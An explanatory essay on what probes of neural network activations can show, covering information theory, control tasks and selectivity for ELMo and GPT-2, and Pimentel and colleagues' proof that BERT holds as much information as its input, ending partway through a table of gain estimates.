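# Containing information versus representing it: what probes of neural networks can and cannot show

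## What it means for a network to contain information, and what more representing could mean

An artificial neural network computes an output from an input through many simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a standard small case, a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its input is 784 numbers, the grey levels of the pixels in a 28-by-28 picture. Its output is ten numbers, one degree of confidence for each digit.

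When a network processes an input, each layer between the input and the output computes a list of numbers called activations. Engineers choose how many activations a layer has, but training determines what they respond to, and a person can't interpret them just by looking at the numbers.

To find out what information a network's activations contain, researchers often train a probe. Suppose a linguist wonders whether a language model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. She takes thousands of sentences in which each word's part of speech is already labeled, runs the sentences through the model, and stores the activations at one layer for each word. She doesn't change the language model. Instead, she trains a separate and usually much smaller model, called the probe, to predict the part of speech from the stored activations alone. She then tests the probe on words she kept out of its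 training. The most common kind of probe is linear. It computes one weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the largest sum.

Probing had its heyday between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Researchers probed for syntactic categories, semantic roles and even sentence length, building a rich catalogue of information present in activations. The survey cautions that the field still has to consider carefully what can be concluded from these findings.

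A probe that predicts part of speech from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model represents parts of speech. Li and colleagues describe a network as two functions, one from the input to the activations and one from the activations to the output. A probe is a third function that also takes the activations as input. Its accuracy depends on the probe itself and on the layers that produce the activations. The experiment does not involve the later layers, so it cannot show whether they use the part-of-speech information.

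### Bits, and why a layer cannot add any

Information theory gives "contains information about" an exact sense. Let Y be the fact of interest and X something that an observer can look at. The entropy of Y measures uncertainty in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

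I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The mutual information between X and Y is zero when they are independent, and it equals H(Y), the entropy of Y, when X determines Y. If X is a report of a fair coin toss that is right three times in four, it carries 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits about the toss. Activations contain information about a fact when their mutual information with it is above zero, which means that some function of the activations, however complicated, predicts the fact better than is possible without them.

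Computation cannot raise the figure. This is the data-processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state for any function t as

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Anyone who has X can compute t(X) and then do whatever someone with only t(X) would do, so they can always do at least as well. If X is a network's input and t is all its layers up to some point, then no layer contains more information than the input does about the digit someone drew, the grammar of a sentence, or anything else the network has access to only through its input.

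The inequality concerns an ideal reader, who already knows how pictures and digits are related and can carry out any calculation on a picture, with no limit on computation. Such a reader doesn't need a network, so the inequality is compatible with a trained network doing something useful to a picture of a digit.

If any function may serve as the probe, the claim that a layer "contains information" about a fact means little. A successful probe then shows that the input held enough information to recover the fact and that the network did not destroy it. Li and colleagues remark that this is largely a statement about the data.

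### Sufficiency and Blackwell's theorem

Processing can discard much of an input and still keep everything relevant to a particular question. Suppose a coin of unknown bias is tossed ten times. There are 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails but only eleven possible totals of heads. Someone estimating the bias needs only the total, because all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely, whatever the bias. The total is therefore *sufficient* for the bias. In general, t(X) is sufficient for Y when I(t(X); Y) = I(X; Y), or, equivalently, when the probabilities for Y given t(X) are the same as those given X. A layer's activations are sufficient for a fact when an unrestricted reader who sees only the activations can infer as much about the fact as one who sees the whole input.

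A count of bits does not show how useful information is for making a decision. The American mathematician David Blackwell answered that question in 1951 and generalised the answer in 1953. A source of evidence can be modelled as a device that emits a signal with probabilities that depend on the true state of the world. A decision-maker observes the signal, chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the action and the state. Blackwell proved that one source is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, whatever their rewards and prior beliefs, exactly when someone who had only the first source could simulate the second by adding noise to the first's signals. Adding noise here includes merging or discarding signals in a fixed way.

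One direction of this result follows from the argument behind the data-processing inequality, since a person with the better source can always produce the worse one from it. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if the second source cannot be produced from the first, there is some decision for which the second does better.

Blackwell's ordering can rank some pairs of sources, as the coin report shows. Someone with a perfectly reliable report can reverse it at random one time in four to get a report that is right three times in four, so no gambler has reason to prefer the less reliable one. Other pairs can't be ranked. Suppose the state of the world is two independent fair bits, and one source reveals the first bit while another reveals the second. Each carries exactly one bit of information about the pair, but neither can replace the other, and which is better depends on the bet.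 Blackwell's ordering is therefore more demanding than a comparison of bit counts, and it leaves a great many pairs of sources unranked.

When a recoding t is invertible, X can be recovered exactly from t(X), so each can be computed from the other without noise. By Blackwell's theorem, the two are then equally useful for every decision. For example, if the 784 pixels of every digit picture are shuffled by one fixed rule, the shuffled pictures are as useful as the originals, though nobody would recognize a seven among them.

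Blackwell's decision-makers, like the ideal reader above, can use any rule to choose an action from a signal, with no limit on computation. If their rules or computation are limited, codes with the same information can differ in usefulness, even when they carry only two bits.

### Two codes for the same two bits

Let a and b be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The target is a XOR b (exclusive or), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. We can encode the two bits as the pair (a, b), the plain code, or as the pair (a, a XOR b), the difference code.

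Each code is an invertible recoding of the other, because a XOR (a XOR b) = b. The target has an entropy of 1 bit, and either code leaves no uncertainty about it. Both codes therefore hold 1 bit about the target, and they are equal by every measure so far.

Now suppose the reader can only be a linear threshold function, which takes a code with entries x₁ and x₂, computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for fixed weights, and outputs "differ" when the sum exceeds a fixed threshold θ. On the difference code, weights of 0 and 1 with a threshold of ½ give the right answer every time, because the sum is just the second entry.

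On the plain code no choice of weights works in all four cases. Getting (0, 0) right requires 0 ≤ θ. Getting (1, 0) and (0, 1) right requires w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, and hence w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ. But getting (1, 1) right requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, a contradiction. So the reader fails in at least one of four equally likely cases and can be right at most 75% of the time. Weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of ½ reach that ceiling:

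| Plain code (a, b) | Difference code (a, a XOR b) | Do they differ? | A best linear answer from the plain code | Linear answer from the difference code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no | no | no |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | no | yes (wrong) | no |

This limit has a long history. Barez and colleagues trace one root of their field to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who in 1969 studied which functions particular neural architectures can represent. XOR became the standard example of a function that a single threshold unit cannot compute.

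A slightly stronger reader gets all four cases right from the plain code. It has two threshold units, one that fires when at least one bit is 1 and another that fires when both are, and a third that outputs "differ" when the first fires and the second does not. The code contained the information throughout, so the 25-point gap in accuracy reflects a mismatch between the code and a class of readers. A fact is therefore *explicit* in some activations only relative to a named and limited class of functions that can read it out. Xu and colleagues quantified this as usable information, the number of bits that a restricted class of predictors can obtain.

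The difference code, in turn, makes the bit b harder to read linearly, because b is the XOR of the code's two entries. A linear reader can read b perfectly from the plain code but with at most 75% accuracy from the difference code.

### Explicit and implicit

The distinction between containing and representing information is older than probing. David Marr (1977), in *Representing Visual Information*, a memo from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, held that the important point about a representation is that it makes certain information explicit. In his theory, vision does this in a sequence of steps. An early process marks the edges, blobs and line ends in an image with tokens, then inserts "virtual lines" between neighbouring tokens to record the distance and direction from one to the other. The tokens' positions already determine these distances and directions, so the lines add no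 information, but they make a later computation easy. Marr reported that a simple algorithm, which tallies the directions of nearby virtual lines and looks for a peak, was enough to account quantitatively for how people see flow in certain patterns of random dots.

Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, added that any representation makes some information easy to recover, while the rest is "pushed into the background and may be quite hard to recover". His example was numerals. Decimal notation makes it obvious that 1,000 is a power of ten, but not that 1,024 is a power of two. Binary does the reverse, since 1,024 is written as a 1 followed by ten zeros and 1,000 as 1111101000. The two codes for a and b differ in the same way.

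Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, proposed that information is explicit for a creature that can get at it in constant time, that is, in a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the problem. He found the usual intuitions about explicitness confused, including the idea that explicit information is "on the surface" of the symbols. On the graded version of his criterion, the more computation a given creature needs to extract the information, the less explicit it is for that creature. The numeral 5 gives the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3,125" does, and that in turn is more explicit than "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125". But a creature that had memorised the powers of five could simply retrieve the answer to the last of these, so the information would be more explicit for it than for a creature that had to calculate the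 root.

*Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) contrasts a structural view of explicitness with a process view, labels it credits to Kirsh. It proposes conditions in between, which keep a structural requirement but treat explicitness as a matter of degree. For neural networks, the part of Kirsh's proposal that has lasted is the idea that explicitness depends on the reader. In the shuffled digits example, a fixed shuffle of the pixels makes the digits unrecognizable to a person, but a linear probe can classify them just as well because each weight can move with its pixel.

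### Decoding a brain area

The same problem arises in neuroscience. The cells that send signals from the eye to the brain already carry all the information the visual system can act on, and later processing can lose some of it but cannot add to it. The neuroscientist David Cox concluded that the problem of vision is one of format and has little to do with information content. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) quotes him and adds that whether information is implicit or explicit always depends on some procedure for reading the code.

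In a typical brain-decoding experiment, volunteers lie in a scanner and look at striped patterns in two different orientations. Researchers record activity across a patch of the brain, train a linear classifier to tell from the activity which pattern was on view, and test it on held-out trials. The classifier is in effect a probe. Ritchie and colleagues argue that it is false to assume, as is common, that a successful result is strong evidence about what the activity represents. They call this assumption the "decoder's dictum".

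Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct a quite reasonable argument that the brain can read whatever a linear classifier can read. If the brain uses patterns of activity as a code, something in the brain must be able to decode them. A downstream neuron plausibly does so by weighting and summing its inputs, much as a linear classifier does. But this similarity doesn't establish the conclusion, because a linear classifier can use any difference in activity that separates the two conditions, whether or not the brain uses that difference. Ritchie and colleagues call such classifiers informationally greedy.

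Decoding accuracy can mislead about which brain area better represents a stimulus. Area V5/MT+ specialises in visual motion, and most of its cells respond to direction, whereas fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) are sensitive to motion. Yet in one brain-scanning study, a decoder reached 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Later work found a response bias tied to direction in V1 but not in V5/MT+, which seems to explain V1's higher accuracy.

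A failure to decode information can also mislead, because the information may still be present. In part of the macaque face-processing system, decoding from brain scans could not identify which face the animal saw, although recordings from single cells show that this information is strongly present in that area.

A defender of the dictum might ask for a link with behaviour, and some results look better on that test. In one experiment, volunteers judged shapes while researchers decoded the shape's category from two brain regions. Both regions contained this information, but the lateral occipital cortex was the only one where decoding worked on trials the volunteer got right and failed on trials the volunteer got wrong, which suggests that only its information drove the answers. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence but think it is insufficient, because a region's information can correlate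 with the information the brain acts on without being used itself. They would prefer a psychological model that predicts behaviour from the structure of the activity. One example they like is the finding that people respond faster to stimuli whose activity patterns lie further from the classifier's dividing line.

Only some of these problems carry over to artificial networks. A brain scanner blurs the activity of huge numbers of neurons into coarse blocks, but a researcher who studies a network can read every activation exactly. The problem with the classifier carries over fully, because a probe can also rely on a difference that the later layers do not use. But the researcher can also overwrite part of the activations in the middle of a run and see what happens to the output, an experiment that is rarely possible in a human brain.

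### Four questions about any claim to represent

Ritchie and colleagues use a modest notion of representation, in which a representation is an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. By this standard, a claim that a network represents some fact raises four separate questions.

Mutual information measures how much information a network's activations contain about a fact. Finding such information shows little when the input already determines the fact, because by the data-processing inequality the activations can't contain more information about it than the input does. A further question is whether the information is explicit, meaning that a given class of decoders can extract it. For neural networks, linear decoders are better justified than most, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations. But training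 has already fixed the next layer's weights, while a probe's weights are fitted separately to recover the fact.

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. Suppose a layer had one extra activation that perfectly recorded whether the current word is a noun, with all its outgoing weights set to zero. A linear probe would read it without error, but changing it could not alter the output. The natural test of use is an intervention, which changes the information inside the network and checks whether the output changes as expected if the network uses that information.

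The last question is whether the information belongs to a world model, which is roughly an internal state that corresponds to the state of the process behind the data. If the data are lists of moves in a board game, for example, that state is the position on the board. Researchers have proposed stricter definitions, not all of which agree. A yes to the other three questions would not settle this one. A language model might detect that a word is a noun and use that to predict the next word, even though nothing inside it corresponds to the situation the sentence describes.

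## Part-of-speech tags in the ELMo language model: did the probe read them or learn them?

A probe for parts of speech can score well even if nothing in a network's activations marks them. Few English words are very ambiguous in their part of speech. For example, "the" is always a determiner, and "kitchen" is nearly always a noun. If a layer merely preserves which word the network is processing, a flexible enough probe can learn each word's tag from the labelled examples and assign that tag when the word appears in new sentences.

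This worry became pressing with ELMo, a 2018 language model that learns to predict each word from the text before it and, separately, from the text after it. Probes could identify words' parts of speech from ELMo's activations with about 97% accuracy. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether this accuracy shows that the activations encode parts of speech or only that the probes learned to tag words. They observed that if a layer loses no information about its input, a flexible probe with enough labelled examples could learn any task from that layer's activations.

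### An untrained network as a baseline

Zhang and Bowman (2018) had already used a remedy in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They ran their probes on trained networks and also on one that still had its random initial weights. The networks were LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word and keep a running state. The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and was trained on about 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, with each word labeled with one of 45 tags.

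The untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one, a language model. This is less surprising given that random weighted sums scramble the information in a sentence but rarely destroy it. Engineers had long used this fact in "reservoir computing", where they fix a random recurrent network and train only the part that reads its output.

Zhang and Bowman then gave the probe only 1% of the labelled sentences. The best language model lost 2 points. The untrained network fell below every trained one, and even below a baseline that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag. They suspected that a probe with plenty of labels identifies the neighbouring words from the activations and memorises which tags go with which combinations. To test this, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word, choosing among about a thousand moderately common ones. The untrained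 network beat all the trained networks at this, so a better record of the neighbouring words cannot explain why the trained networks tagged better.

An untrained baseline uses the same probe on an untrained network to isolate what training added. It doesn't show how much of the trained network's score comes from the probe memorising. A gap of 3 points might mean that training taught the network little about grammar, or that a strong probe made up for most of what the untrained network lacked.

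### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang kept the network fixed and changed the task. Their control task uses the distinction between a word type, which is a distinct word, and a token, which is one occurrence of it. "The cat saw the dog" has five tokens but four types, because "the" occurs twice. For each type in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to the tags' frequencies in the real data. They then relabelled every token with the tag of its type. "Kitchen" might be tagged as a past-tense verb, and it would then have that tag in every sentence of the training and test data.

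Grammar, meaning, context and the labels of other words don't help predict a word's label. The probe must identify the word from the activations and produce the label that word had in training. It can only guess the label of a word that never occurred in training, so its highest possible accuracy is the share of test tokens whose word types did occur there, plus the few it guesses correctly.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

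selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

A high value means that the probe does well on real tags and would do much worse on arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on layer 1 of ELMo with 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English:

| Probe on ELMo's layer 1 | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
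| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 intermediate sums | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the 1,000-unit probe differ by a tenth of a point on real tags but by more than 21 points on random tags, a difference that real-tag accuracy alone would hide. The larger probe can memorise an arbitrary label for nearly every word, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is poor evidence that ELMo marks parts of speech. The linear probe also memorises many labels, since it gets 71.2% of the random ones right.

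Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen activations while the probe trains, was then the most popular way of restraining a probe, but it did not make the larger probe more selective. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity and lowered its accuracy on real tags by a tenth of a point. Ten units are enough to distinguish 45 tags but leave less room for memorizing thousands of arbitrary pairings. Training on fewer sentences and using weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also raised selectivity, but only within narrow ranges of settings.

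The results were less clear for dependency edge prediction, a harder task in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on in the sentence's grammatical tree. The control version randomly assigns each word type always to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. The bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0% on the real task. After tuning for selectivity, the bilinear probe scored 91.0% and the one-hidden-layer probe 90.5%, but a probe with two hidden layers scored 92.8%, with a selectivity of only 3.0. Hewitt and Liang inferred that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntactic trees, so a researcher might sometimes prefer the less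 selective probe.

They also compared the mistakes the part-of-speech probes made. The larger probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but it often mislabelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They guessed that the larger probe picked up signs of plurality and of being a proper noun separately and combined them into a category the activations had not marked.

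### Which layer of ELMo represents parts of speech better?

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag more accurately from layer 1 of ELMo than from layer 2, which suggests that layer 1 represents parts of speech better, but selectivity suggests the opposite. The figures below are for the linear probe. The untrained row is for an LSTM with random weights that runs on ELMo's trained word vectors, so it has some information about words but has learned nothing about context. The random-tag column is calculated by subtracting selectivity from part-of-speech accuracy.

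| Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 are 0.6 points more accurate than probes on layer 2, but their selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang proposed that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, and because a word's identity is a strong hint to its tag, a probe on layer 1 can rely on it more. Probes on layer 2 are barely more accurate than probes on the untrained network, and with one hidden layer they are slightly less accurate (97.0% against 97.1%). Accuracy alone therefore gives little evidence that layer 2 learned anything about parts of speech. But its probes tag about as well as those on the untrained network while being worse at memorising words, so they probably rely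 on something the network learned in training.

They were right to leave open which layer represents parts of speech better, since neither score shows what the rest of the network uses. They concluded more generally that a probe is more like a craftsperson than a thermometer, because its result depends on its own ability to learn as well as on the representation it is given.

### Is memorising a fault?

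Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probing needs controls but objected to this one. They pointed out that the best solution to a control task has no learned parameters at all. It is a lookup table: if a word occurred in the training data, return the label it had there, and otherwise return the most frequent label. Its accuracy is

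accuracy = 1 − (share of test tokens with unseen words) × (share of test tokens without the most frequent label)

Suppose, with made-up rates, that 5% of the test tokens are words missing from the table and that the most frequent label covers 20% of tokens. The table is right on the other 95%, and guessing the most frequent label is right on a fifth of the missing words. The total is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.96, so the table scores 96% without any knowledge of language.

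Hewitt and Liang would not dispute the arithmetic, since they designed the control task to reward pure memory and described almost the same ceiling. The objection is that the control task contains no ambiguity, because each word type has one fixed label. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, so a real tagger has to use the context to decide, whereas in the control task "love" always has the same label. A probe's control score therefore measures how well it memorises words. On the real task, the probe might also learn from its training data how context settles ambiguous cases, and the control score would not reflect that.

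Pimentel and colleagues then asked why a probe should be penalised for memorising. They argued that people who learn a language memorise a great deal, especially word meanings, and that choosing the most selective probe amounts to choosing one that is bad at memorising. This is a fair point about language, but it doesn't quite address the concern about probes, which is whether the network or the probe did the memorising. A probe that memorises from the linguist's labels that "kitchen" is a noun would do the same on any layer that preserved the word, so its success doesn't show that ELMo had memorised it. Selectivity is meant to detect memorising by the probe, but it can also penalise a probe for reading information that the network does store word by word.

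Their deeper complaint was that the choice between "the activations encode it" and "the probe learned it" is a false one. They took the aim of probing to be an estimate of mutual information. A probe's loss is its average surprise, in bits, at the correct tag, and whatever the probe,

I(R; Y) ≥ H(Y) − loss

where R stands for the activations and Y for the tag. A better probe has a lower loss and so gives a tighter estimate. It follows that a researcher should always use the best probe available, however complex. On this view the errors with "Systems" are a reason to train a better probe, and layer 2's poor showing with the one-hidden-layer probe is too.

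Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied with the same algebra. Written as an equation, the loss is

loss = H(Y) − I(R; Y) + gap

where the gap measures how far the probe's predictions fall short of the best predictions anyone could make from R. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tags have an entropy of 3.6 bits. One layer holds 3.3 bits about them and its probe has a gap of 0.2, while another holds 3.2 bits and its probe has a gap of 0.1. Both probes have a loss of 0.5 bits. A low loss can thus come from rich activations or from a probe that has learned the task well, which is the distinction Hewitt and Liang drew. Pimentel and colleagues had a partial defence ready, as they called the choice false only if "or" excludes both being true at once.

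Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the control task with Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, which keeps the labels and removes the context from the activations. The two methods have nearly the same error if both controls are perfectly random and researchers measure both with loss instead of accuracy. The experimental support is much weaker. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the two methods' rankings of the probes correlated at 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because selectivity computed from accuracy and selectivity computed from loss agree no better, at 0.13, 0.06 and 0.06. But those figures seem more like a warning, because the seemingly harmless switch from accuracy to loss produces an almost unrelated ranking of probes.

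Pimentel and colleagues are right about mutual information, but they also prove that BERT, another language model of the period, holds exactly as much information about a sentence's tags as the sentence itself, so a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network. They accept that researchers who prefer simple probes instead want to know whether the network has put the information in a form that later stages can easily use, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Selectivity is a rough substitute for such a definition. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered another, which measures how compactly one can transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, and reported that it needs no tuning for selectivity.

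### A probe on which the two controls disagree

The untrained baseline and the control task can disagree about whether a probe is trustworthy, even though both are meant to guard against the same mistake. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found such a case in *Probing via Prompting*. They used the small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and turned tagging into text completion. GPT-2 receives the sentence, a separator and the word to be tagged, and its next token must be one of a set of new symbols that stand for the tags. Only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens in front of the text is trained. They compared this method with a linear probe and a probe with hidden layers, and ran all three on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

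| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Real tags, random GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, random GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| Hidden layers | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |

Prompting is the best of the three probes when judged by the untrained baseline. It is the most accurate on the trained network, and on the untrained one it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.58%. But it is the worst of the three on the control task, where it gets 74.48% of the random tags right and has a selectivity of 19.80, compared with 24.43 for the probe with hidden layers and 40.81 for the linear probe.

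The last column helps explain the conflict. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that random labels cannot be in the activations, so a probe's score on them must come from the probe itself. If that were the whole story, a probe should learn the random labels about equally well from any activations, but all three probes did far worse when GPT-2's weights were random. A control score therefore also depends on the activations, in particular on how easily the probe can tell from them which word is present. The ELMo results had already shown this, since the same linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right from layer 1 and 65.2% from layer 2. Selectivity is therefore a property of the probe and the activations together, not of the probe alone.

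A prompting probe can still learn, though. With the trained GPT-2, the prefix memorised three-quarters of a set of meaningless labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan acknowledge that the prefix has trainable parameters and might learn the task on its own. They suggest that it may work by steering the computation inside the network's layers, which random weights would disrupt. If so, a low score on the random network shows that the prefix needs a working network to do anything, including memorise. An untrained baseline is a fair control only if the probe can memorise as well from the untrained network as from the trained one, and here it could not.

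### Choosing the control to fit the shortcut

The ELMo results and models are now dated, but the method of giving every word type a random tag is still used where it fits. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used it when probing seven language models on six African languages. Selectivity was positive at every layer except in Igbo, whose language family is thinly covered in the models' training data, and it was highest in the deeper layers. The method did not work for two other tasks, because a news article's topic belongs to the whole text rather than to any word type, and the name of a person or place can span several words. For both tasks, they used networks with random weights as the baseline instead.

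Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, applied the logic of the control task without using word types. They studied two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 reasoning tasks. Each model answers a question once after writing out its reasoning step by step (a chain of thought) and once directly. The researchers take the activations at one layer for one token of the written reasoning and use them to replace the activations at the end of the prompt in the direct run. If the direct run now gives the correct answer, they label the copied activations "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They then use a linear probe to predict the label from the activations.

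The probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen recovering case above a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is chance. On questions the probe had not seen, the average was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so the probe might only detect how far along the text a token is and predict the success rate at that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore tied their control labels to position in two ways.

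In the origin control, all activations at the same position get one random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying where in the reasoning they come from. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the activations at each position. Every position keeps its true success rate, so a probe can beat chance only by predicting that rate.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Selectivity, origin control | Selectivity, within-position control |
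|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

The within-position control probes reached only 0.552 and 0.532, so position explains little of the result. The exception is the Qwen probe on Causal Judgement, a set of yes-or-no questions about what caused what. It scored 0.524, with a selectivity of −0.021 against the origin control and 0.042 against the other. Even on this task, Mehrafarin and Konstas raised the model's accuracy from 56% to 86% using activations they built for each question by taking the average of its recovering cases and subtracting half the average of its failed ones. Their procedure uses the correct answers, so it can't replace a probe, but it shows that a linear probe can fail even when the activations differ in a way that affects the output.

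Neither control rules out another shortcut. Activations at the same position come from different questions, and questions whose reasoning contains many recovering tokens may be easy ones. A probe that detected easy questions would do well on the real labels and fail on the shuffled ones, so its selectivity would look just as good. Ruling this out would take a further control, such as scoring the probe separately within each question.

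## BERT holds no more information than the sentence it reads

Pimentel and colleagues objected to control tasks, but they also had a deeper objection to probing. If a probe is meant to measure how much information a network's activations hold about parts of speech, they argued, the experiment is unnecessary, because the activations hold exactly as much as the sentence does. They stated this for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, but the proof applies to almost any network.

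BERT reads a whole sentence at once, and the activations it computes for each word depend on the words on both sides. The activations for "love" therefore differ between "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". A probe might use the difference to classify "love" as the subject of the first sentence and the object of the second.

The argument builds on the view that a probe estimates mutual information, as H(tag) minus the probe's loss. The estimate can't be too high, because even a probe that gave the true probability of every tag given the activations would have a loss of H(tag | activations). On this view, a linear probe has no special merit, and it will often underestimate the mutual information.

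### The proof

The proof needs one assumption, which is that BERT never produces the same activations twice, whether for different sentences or for different positions in one sentence. If so, there is a function that takes the activations and returns the sentence. Call it BERT⁻¹. It may be absurdly hard to compute, but the data-processing inequality holds for all functions, easy or hard. Applying the inequality twice gives

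I(tag; sentence) ≥ I(tag; BERT(sentence)) ≥ I(tag; BERT⁻¹(BERT(sentence))) = I(tag; sentence)

The first step holds because BERT computes its activations from the sentence, and the second because BERT⁻¹ computes its output from the activations. That output is the original sentence, so the chain ends with the quantity it began with, and everything in between must be equal to it:

I(tag; BERT(sentence)) = I(tag; sentence)

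BERT's activations are therefore sufficient for parts of speech, and by the same argument for every other fact about the sentence. The claim that they hold as much information as the sentence assumes that no two sentences share the same activations. If two did, BERT might hold less information than the sentence, but it still could not hold more.

The proof does not depend on training. A copy of BERT with random weights holds just as many bits about parts of speech as the trained model, as long as it also gives different sentences different activations. So does a machine that assigns each sentence its own fixed list of random numbers, regardless of its words. Pimentel and colleagues note that two such lists would be identical with probability zero. Someone with the complete table of sentences and lists could therefore use a list to look up its sentence, then work out the part-of-speech tags.

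Zhu and Rudzicz attributed a low loss either to activations rich in information about the tags or to a small gap between the probe's predictions and the best possible ones. But if the activations for each word identify the whole sentence in both a trained network and an untrained one, the mutual information is the same in both, so any difference in loss comes from the gap. When a probe does better on the trained network, the form of that network's activations made the tags easier for it to learn.

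### What the context adds

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, and they built one from the data-processing inequality. A control function processes the activations so as to remove some of their information. Their choice removes the context. Because each word's activations are unique, some function maps them back to the word, and a lookup table can then supply a vector for that word which is the same in every sentence. The *gain* is what this loses:

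gain = I(tag; activations) − I(tag; word vector) = H(tag | word vector) − H(tag | activations)

The gain can't be negative. With perfect probes and a different vector for each word, it would equal the information that the rest of the sentence gives about the tag once the word is known. That quantity does not depend on BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that we would therefore learn about English or Turkish from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

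They estimated the gain anyway, in eleven languages, using a version of BERT trained on many languages at once. Their main source of context-free vectors was fastText, a method that learns one vector per word from large amounts of text. For each estimate they trained 50 probes of varying depth and size, chose the one with the lowest loss on validation data and measured its loss on test data. They did this for part-of-speech tags and for dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object. For dependency labels the probe received the vectors of both words. All the amounts in the table except the number of training words are in bits:

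| Language | Training words (tags) | H(tag) | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Gain, tags | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
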